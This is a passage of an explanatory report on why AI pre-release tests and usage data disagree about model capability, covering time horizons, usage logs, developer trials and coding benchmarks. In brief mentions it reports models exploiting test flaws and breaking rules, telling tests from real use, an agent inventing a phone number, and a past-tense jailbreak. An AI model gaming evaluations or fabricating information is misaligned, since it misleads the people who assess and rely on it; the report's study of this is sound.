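# When Usage Data and Pre-Release Tests Disagree About What an AI Model Can Do

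## Tests before release and records of use

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models learn what a model can do mainly from tests that they and outside experts run before release, and from records of how people use the model afterward. These sources often disagree. A model with excellent test scores may turn out to be of little help to a hospital or a software team, and a model that failed a test of some dangerous skill may show that skill once users give it better tools. Companies and governments base safety measures on this evidence, so it matters which source they believe when the two conflict.

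### What each source consists of

A pre-release evaluation is any test of a model before its developer offers it to users. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. For example, a tester gives the model several hundred bug reports from real software projects and the code, and a program checks whether each repair works. The score is the share of bugs that the model fixed. Other evaluations include expert trials, in which specialists judge the model's work or measure how much it helps a beginner, and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to draw harmful abilities or behaviour out of the model. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), companies generally test with a mix of artificial prompts, hand-written prompts and real user prompts, which they choose for being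 difficult, high in severity or adversarial. Prompts chosen this way suit a stress test but are a poor sample of ordinary use.

Deployment telemetry, or usage data, is what a company records while a model is in use: conversations, tool calls (commands the model sends to other software, such as a web search), estimates of success, ratings, complaints and reports of misuse. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula, gets a wrong answer, asks twice more and clicks the thumbs-down button. The company's log then holds three requests, three answers and a rating. An analyst has to infer whether the formula worked in the end.

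Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that companies need records of use because most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service keeps running, whether it is transparent and of high quality for the people who use it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with regulations, and how it affects society. Much of this has little to do with what a model can do, so a company may hold a great deal of telemetry but few records that bear on a particular dangerous skill.

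### Capability and propensity

Many apparent conflicts between tests and usage data arise because they measured different things. A capability is what a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to do it. A propensity is how often a model does something in ordinary conditions, whether or not anyone tries to bring it about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes this as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

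A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because a tendency, such as a bias, leads it to a bad choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The bias makes it assign people badly, although it could find the best arrangement if those factors were absent. The paper also describes a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is best because its average winnings are $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the last. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

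A standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability changes with θ − b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always raises the probability of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead multiply a rising curve of this kind by a falling one. The product is highest in a middle band and declines on either side, because too much of a propensity such as caution can ruin a task, as can too little. They tried the method on six families of language models and predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

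Confusing capability with propensity can easily make tests and usage records seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose expert testers, after weeks of work, get a model to write a program that breaks into a server, while the company's records of several million conversations contain no such program. Both findings can be true, because the testers measured what the model can do, while the records reflect how often it does so in ordinary use, where few people ask for such a program and the model's safeguards block most of those requests. Someone who concludes from the records that the testers exaggerated is using evidence about propensity to judge capability. A company makes the reverse mistake when it answers complaints that its model invents legal citations by pointing to a test in which the model cited correctly.

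A single run can provide evidence about both a model's capabilities and its behaviour. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The published app is good evidence of a capability, but one run gives almost no idea how often the agent would make up information like this.

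Estimating a model's propensity for a behaviour requires counting how often it occurs, so rare behaviours require very large samples. OpenAI notes that a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance that the sample includes one is about one in ten.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions, further training or better software around it.

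How close the bound is to a model's true ability depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out that ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop) raised one model's success at exploiting a type of software flaw from 5% to 71%. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model.

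The same reasoning applies to usage data. Each user's request is another attempt, and most attempts are made with little skill or patience. Even if thousands of casual users fail to get a model to design a working circuit, an engineer with the right tools may still succeed. If one user succeeds and someone checks that the circuit works, the lower bound on the model's capability rises, however poorly the model did in the laboratory. When tests and usage data conflict about a capability, a verified success from either source therefore outweighs failures from the other.

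The word "verified" matters a good deal in that rule, because a model may have passed a test whose answers were in its training data, or a user may have done the hard part. Kapoor and colleagues allow human help in their trials so that a trivial obstacle does not end the run, but they admit that it can become hard to separate the agent's work from the human's. They add that one success out of many attempts shows that a task is feasible but may reveal little about what a typical attempt would achieve.

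A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, but only on the tasks in the test. A test can still overstate a model because people read the score as a measure of something wider. Barnett and Thiergart use the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. A tester can expect a similar result on other questions from the same set, but real security problems do not come from that set, and the model may do better or worse on them.

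Developers nevertheless want upper bounds, because a common argument for releasing a model without special protections is that it cannot do serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind makes this argument. The company defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which misuse could occur, and ties each to a score on a set of dangerous tasks. If the model stays below that score, the company can make what the paper calls an "inability" case and add no safeguards.

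In its strongest form, Barnett and Thiergart's argument would rule out every case of this kind. But they leave some room for cases about human misuse, because testers then need to consider only what a human attacker could get out of the model. If the testers are better at this than the attackers, their failure is some evidence that the attackers will fail too. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company did. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on who failed and who might try next. If experts try for months and fail, that is fair evidence that an amateur will fail too, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence service will.

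### Two directions of disagreement

Records of use may show less capability than the tests did. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and repeatedly finds that systems with strong benchmark results were not reliably useful. Kapoor and colleagues offer reasons for this gap: developers can train towards any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, test questions leak into training data, and benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work.

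Use may also reveal abilities that tests missed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned of "capability overhang", meaning abilities in a model that researchers have not noticed. Some low scores come from accidents of the test. For example, an agent that could do the task may get stuck on a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, or hit a limit on how many requests it can send. Cost also limits tests. The App Store trial cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. Such runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so benchmarks mostly measure what a model does on a small budget.

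The problem is best known as the "evaluation gap". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They write that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. They also warn that tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

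They trace the gap to three weaknesses of testing. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are supposed to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the answer by a shortcut. Good benchmark results do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. And no set of tests can anticipate every way a system will fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

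For the second weakness, Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This example concerns a propensity, and it gives usage data only limited support because the researchers found the errors by experiment. Better-chosen tests could therefore have found them before release. A medical study that the report also cites gives usage data stronger support. In that study, models with good benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

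### The decisions that depend on the evidence

Test results and usage records can affect whether a company releases a model, adds or relaxes safeguards, or withdraws the model. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and rules that restrict some abilities to vetted users. If a company relies on evidence that understates what a model can do, it may release a dangerous model with too little protection. If the evidence overstates the model's abilities, the company may turn away students and researchers for no benefit, or let a hospital rely on a system that does not work there.

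One source overrides the other when the two support different decisions and a company acts on the first. Usage data override tests if a company adds safeguards because users have carried out a serious attack with a model, even though the model scored below the threshold in testing. Tests override usage data if the company keeps a filter on questions about pathogens because of its test results, although its logs show no attempts at misuse.

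At a first release, the choice hardly arises, because there are no records of outside use yet. Several companies were in this position in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. Withdrawal, the last of the four decisions, is possible only if the company keeps control of its model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies, and people can run them where no one is monitoring.

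Some usage data can exist even before release. The company's staff may have worked with the new model for weeks, and the company has records of customers using earlier models. OpenAI has used about 1.3 million conversations with earlier models and 120,000 runs of a coding agent by its employees to estimate how new models would behave. Both sources have limits. People ask an older model for what they think it can do, and may ask a more capable one for quite different things. Employees of an AI company know better than most how to get good work out of a model, but few of them regularly try to misuse it.

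## How long a task Claude can do: tests and usage logs give different answers

By January 2026, there were three published estimates of how long a task Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete half the time. All three measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated about 2 hours based on tests. Anthropic (2026) then studied how people had used Claude in November 2025, mostly with this model. It estimated about 3.5 hours for requests through the API, which businesses use to connect their own software to the model, and about 19 hours for conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

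### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calls its measure the time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, although for some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. The testers choose a scaffold using a small practice set. They then run the model six times on each main task, without human help and with limits on time and how much text it can produce.

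METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, using the same form as the educational-testing model described earlier but with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The probability of success is σ(a(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the probability is one half.

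One of the original research's main authors writes in a note for METR that the margin of error on these estimates has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For Sonnet 4.5, that would mean a range of one to four hours, which includes the API figure of 3.5 hours. Measurement error alone may therefore explain the smaller of the two disagreements, but the 19-hour figure needs another explanation.

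### Where the 3.5 and 19 hours come from

Anthropic (2026) used usage logs instead of setting tasks and timing people. For the full report of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, it took random samples of a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November. Claude read each one and estimated how long the work would have taken a person and whether it had succeeded. The researchers grouped the results by occupational task, such as "modifying software to correct errors", using O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs. For each task with at least 100 conversations, they calculated the average success rate and average human time, then fitted a straight line to these averages.

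On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, well inside the range of the data. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the report says the 19-hour figure comes from "extrapolating" the line. That is about six times the estimated 3.1 hours a person would have needed for the average Claude.ai task. Grouping requests by occupational task extends the extrapolation further, because a task that includes a few 20-hour projects probably also includes many one-hour requests.

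The 19-hour estimate for Claude.ai is fragile, as a rough calculation shows. The overall success rate there was 67%. A line that passes through 67% at 3.1 hours and reaches 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If the true decline were two points per hour, the line would reach 50% at less than 12 hours. Because the slope is so shallow, small errors in the success rate matter too. If Claude judged its own work five points too generously, the corrected line would reach 50% at about 14 hours. On the API, where the line is steeper, the same error would lower the estimate from 3.5 hours to roughly 2, which is METR's figure.

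Errors of this size are quite possible. Anthropic checked Claude's judgments against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, and for the API it used internal and artificial data. It describes the measures as "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact. They are good enough to establish that Claude fails more often on longer tasks, but they are a weak basis for estimating the length at which it fails half the time, because a transcript often ends before anyone has found out whether the work was good.

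Across all API records, Claude's success rate was 49% and the average task length was only 1.7 hours, yet the fitted line stays above 50% until 3.5 hours. This is probably because the line was fitted to occupational tasks rather than to individual records. Correcting software errors made up one in ten API records, but a fit of this kind may give it no more weight than a task with a hundred records. The 1.7-hour average covers tasks of many lengths, so it is not a time horizon, but it is much closer to METR's result than the headline figure is.

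The API records may also understate the success rate. Anthropic cannot link API requests, so each record contains a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A reply that completes one step of a long job may look like a failure when Claude judges it alone.

### How users' choices raise the success rate

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Anthropic calls this a fundamental difference between the two measures, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can matter.

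Suppose the model completes 70% of the four-hour tasks that suit it and 10% of those that don't, and that half of all four-hour tasks suit it. Its success rate on all four-hour tasks is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. If users have learned what the model is good at, so that 90% of the four-hour tasks they bring suit it, the success rate in the logs will be 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%. The same model then has a 50% time horizon below four hours when measured on all tasks and above four hours when measured from the logs.

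This kind of choice can also flatten the whole line. Longer tasks are presumably less likely to suit the model, so suppose that the suitable share is 90% at one hour, 50% at four hours and 20% at sixteen. The true success rate then falls from 64% to 40% to 22%. But if users filter well enough that 90% of the tasks they bring are suitable at every length, the success rate in the logs stays at 64%. The line never reaches 50%, so the time horizon read from it would seem unlimited. Real users can't filter this well, but even partial filtering would give a shallow slope like the one on Claude.ai.

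METR's results suggest that tasks of similar length do divide in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. A user who had learned to avoid the tasks it always fails would see a success rate of 75%.

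The difference in subject matter between METR's tasks and ordinary conversations probably explains only part of the gap. Only about a third of Claude.ai conversations concerned computing or mathematics, and Claude did better on everyday requests: it rated 78% of those about managing personal life as successful, against 61% for a large group of software requests. But even 61% is higher than METR's results would predict. Those software requests would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average, and METR's curve for Sonnet 4.5 is below 50% at that length, though the average may hide many short requests.

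Users' choice of tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is. People may save their hardest problems for it, and they may bring harder ones when a better model comes out. Anthropic warns that its chart might therefore show no improvement for a more capable model. For example, if only 30% of the four-hour tasks that users bring are suitable, the logs show 28% success for a model whose true rate is 40%.

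Users' help during the conversation raises the success rate in the logs further. In the example with 64% success, suppose users notice wrong answers and explain the problem, and this turns a third of the failures into successes. The failure rate falls from 36% to 24%, so the logs show 76% success for a model that would complete 40% of four-hour tasks on its own.

Dividing up the work can have an even larger effect. Suppose a four-hour job has four one-hour steps, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. Working alone, it completes the whole job 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If a user checks every step and asks for one more attempt whenever it is wrong, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 85%. This assumes that the user can recognise a bad step and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the user also starts a new conversation for each step, the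 four-hour job appears in the logs as four successful one-hour tasks.

Anthropic thinks that help of this kind may explain why success was higher on Claude.ai than on the API (67% against 49%). But the two services also attract different users with different tasks, so fixing the task is a better way to isolate the effect of working with a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that did this. Participants each had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody could choose an easier task, so the difference must come from the models and how people worked with them. Because the pilot used only one task, it is weak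 evidence about other kinds of work.

The 2-hour and 19-hour figures therefore estimate different things. METR estimated what Sonnet 4.5 could do alone on software tasks chosen by someone else. The Claude.ai figure projects how well people do with Claude on work they chose themselves, and it relies too heavily on extrapolation to be used as a measurement. It is not evidence that METR's tests missed an ability to complete two-day projects unaided.

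### Five-hour tasks and 42-minute turns

With a newer model, Anthropic's usage data seemed to err in the opposite direction. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in a single turn. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

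The 42 minutes is the time Claude spent working, while METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the same task, so the gap doesn't show that people let Claude do only a seventh of what it can. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code may well include tasks at the edge of the model's horizon. Running time also depends on things unrelated to difficulty, such as how fast the computer and the test program run.

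Anthropic writes that the two numbers are not directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. It still concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. This differs from the capability overhang described earlier because here the developer knows about the ability but users don't use it.

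Anthropic has two other arguments for the overhang. One is that the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. This suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects or improvements to the product played a part. But people adopt new models gradually, which would also smooth out a jump in ability. The other argument is that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Claude had presumably not become less able, so this is good evidence that turn length can change when capability doesn't, though it doesn't show how much capability is going unused.

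The other argument is based on how Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code. From August to December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One would expect both changes if the models were improving and people were adjusting. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need to know what would have happened if people had intervened less often.

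The reasons turns end are more informative. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), but in 12% it needed passwords or other access, and in 13% the request was vague or incomplete. When users interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). METR writes its tasks so that no such access or information is missing. A model that stops for a password could not have continued, however capable it was. Stops for approval, which made up 11% of Claude's pauses, are more likely to reflect unused ability, as are some of the stops to offer a choice.

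Users may also have sound reasons to keep tasks short. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and few people would delegate work at that failure rate if they had to find and fix the failures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that at an 80% success rate the model's horizon was only 27 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that METR's 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, which would make it 32 minutes. An agent several times faster than a person would finish a task of that length in well under 15 minutes. Judging by METR's results, turns of a few minutes are therefore about right for someone who wants an 80% success rate.

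Some overhang probably exists, since new users in particular tend to approve Claude's actions one at a time. But neither the turn lengths nor the comparison with METR shows how large it is. A direct test would be to take a random sample of real tasks in which users stepped in, let the model continue from that point without them, and have experts judge the results.

### Newer models and a gap in the other direction

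METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough to measure new models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the test grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and that the number of tasks taking a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, the top of the margin of error fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The margin was wide again for the next model, Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the test as nearly saturated, meaning that the model had solved so many tasks that few remained to show its limit. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

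Cheating added to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test or broke its rules.

The human times behind the scale are also uncertain. METR ignores failed human attempts when estimating how long a task takes, although a professional who gives up after six hours has shown that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting these attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The speed of progress was much more robust, with the horizons' doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

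An hour of human time also doesn't always represent the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

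METR published a larger revision in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some without a clear right answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse where the work called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

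By then, some usage data pointed to much shorter horizons than the tests did. OpenAI has measured how often coding agents complete tasks from its own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses this data and similar figures from Google to calculate horizons at 80% success. It finds that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

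Those ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on a different index. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the researchers' requests may be impossible, which would lower any worker's success rate. But the direction of the gap makes sense. OpenAI counted only tasks that the agents finished without help, which removes one of the two effects that raised Claude's figures. The tasks were also real work inside a company, where much depends on unwritten knowledge and success is harder to define. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

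Task choice also affects the success rates in OpenAI's records. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If researchers handed over only the checks, the agents' success rate in the company's logs would be more than three times as high as if they handed over only the inference work. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the same researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. When tasks get harder as the success rate rises, the success rate alone understates how much the agents have improved.

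## Coding and medical tests that overstated the benefit to users

A model's success rate on tests or in usage logs doesn't show how much time the model saves people or whether it helps them make better decisions. Researchers can measure these benefits with a randomised trial, by randomly choosing who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for. METR ran such a trial with software developers in early 2025, and the benefit was far smaller than experts and the developers had expected.

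### Developers who were slower with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers listed their tasks first, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

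Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval barely excludes zero, so the trial is better evidence that AI gave these developers no large speedup than of the exact size of the slowdown.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their error was mainly about the effect of AI.

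This problem affects usage data as well as tests. A company relying on these developers' opinions would have concluded that its tool saved them a fifth of their time. Many of them also kept using Cursor, and the company could have taken that as further evidence of a benefit. They may have had other good reasons to keep it, since some said working with AI took less effort, but neither their opinions nor their continued use measured speed.

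Screen recordings and interviews suggest why the developers were slower with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. On tasks where they used AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew many unwritten rules that the AI had no access to. The slowdown was also greater on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help.

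Earlier experiments had found large speedups on simpler work. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, people built a basic web server 56% faster with AI. That task needed no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. Both results can be correct, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or to developers working on unfamiliar code.

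### Why the follow-up probably understated the benefit

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were becoming common. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

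METR considered these estimates unreliable because developers increasingly avoided working without AI. Some declined to join because random assignment would make them do about half their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

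Holding back such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 40 hours to 32, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks on which AI helps, AI cuts the total for the remaining seven from 28 hours to 26, and the trial measures a saving of only about 7%.

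The absence of the most enthusiastic AI users has a similar effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some participants were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest unaided tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

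Users' choice of tasks probably raised the success rate in Claude's usage logs, whereas here the developers' choices lowered the measured benefit.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used the trial's data to estimate how much larger the true speedup might be. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing from the data, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall speedup would be about 20%.

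That 20% is an illustration, and TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure. But even this method can't account for tasks that differ from everything in the trial, such as the one that would take two hours instead of 20. The follow-up gives some reason to think AI had become more useful since the first trial, but little idea of how useful.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

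Test scores can overstate the benefit to users for at least three reasons. The test may not resemble real work, the model may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, or people may have trouble getting a good answer and acting on it. Other studies have examined these causes separately, which makes it easier to tell whether a disappointing result is due to a limit in the model's abilities.

When METR began its first trial, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark uses automatic tests to check each fix, but in a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also has to approve the fix.

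METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how much this extra step matters. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the project. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the models' results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

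Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not properly fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. In those cases, the benchmark had counted a failure as a success. Maintainers rejected other changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which a model may well be able to follow if someone points them out. METR therefore does not claim to have found a limit on capability. It also notes that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. But each round of review takes up a person's time, as it did in the first trial.

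Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request check one specific change, so they may reject another valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed change for only one issue. METR's study is small, though, with old issues from three projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also found signs that the gap was widening over time, but these largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best at their release.

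### Requests that leave out what the user wants

Benchmarks also tend to give a model more detailed instructions than users do. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark tasks with 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. The others often explained how to reproduce a bug, what the program should do instead and which software the person was using.

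The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, without changing the underlying problems. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second in the ranking, overtaking a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task.

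When Kim and colleagues made the wording of requests casual but kept all the information, success on bug fixes did not change on average. Whether the request described the desired behaviour mattered most. Leaving this out of bug reports lowered the success of four models by about 8 points, while leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's computer made little difference.

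For example, the request "this crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves open whether the program should display an error message, return an empty result or ask for the input again. An agent might write working code for one of these and fail because the tests require another. Some of the 6.4-point drop may therefore come from tests rejecting solutions that a real user would have accepted, which is the reason OpenAI gives for distrusting strict tests.

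When the agent's guess really is wrong, the failure is only partly about capability. No model can know a preference that the user hasn't stated and the code doesn't reveal, but a good one may infer it from the rest of the project or ask. The test didn't allow questions, whereas a real user can answer them or correct the first attempt, so the drop is a better estimate of the effect on a first attempt than over a whole conversation. The seven models also didn't include the strongest of the time, which might infer more.

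### Right once, but not every time

A model can also fail some of the time at a task it is able to do. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four similar ones to see whether a model that could answer one could also answer the rest.

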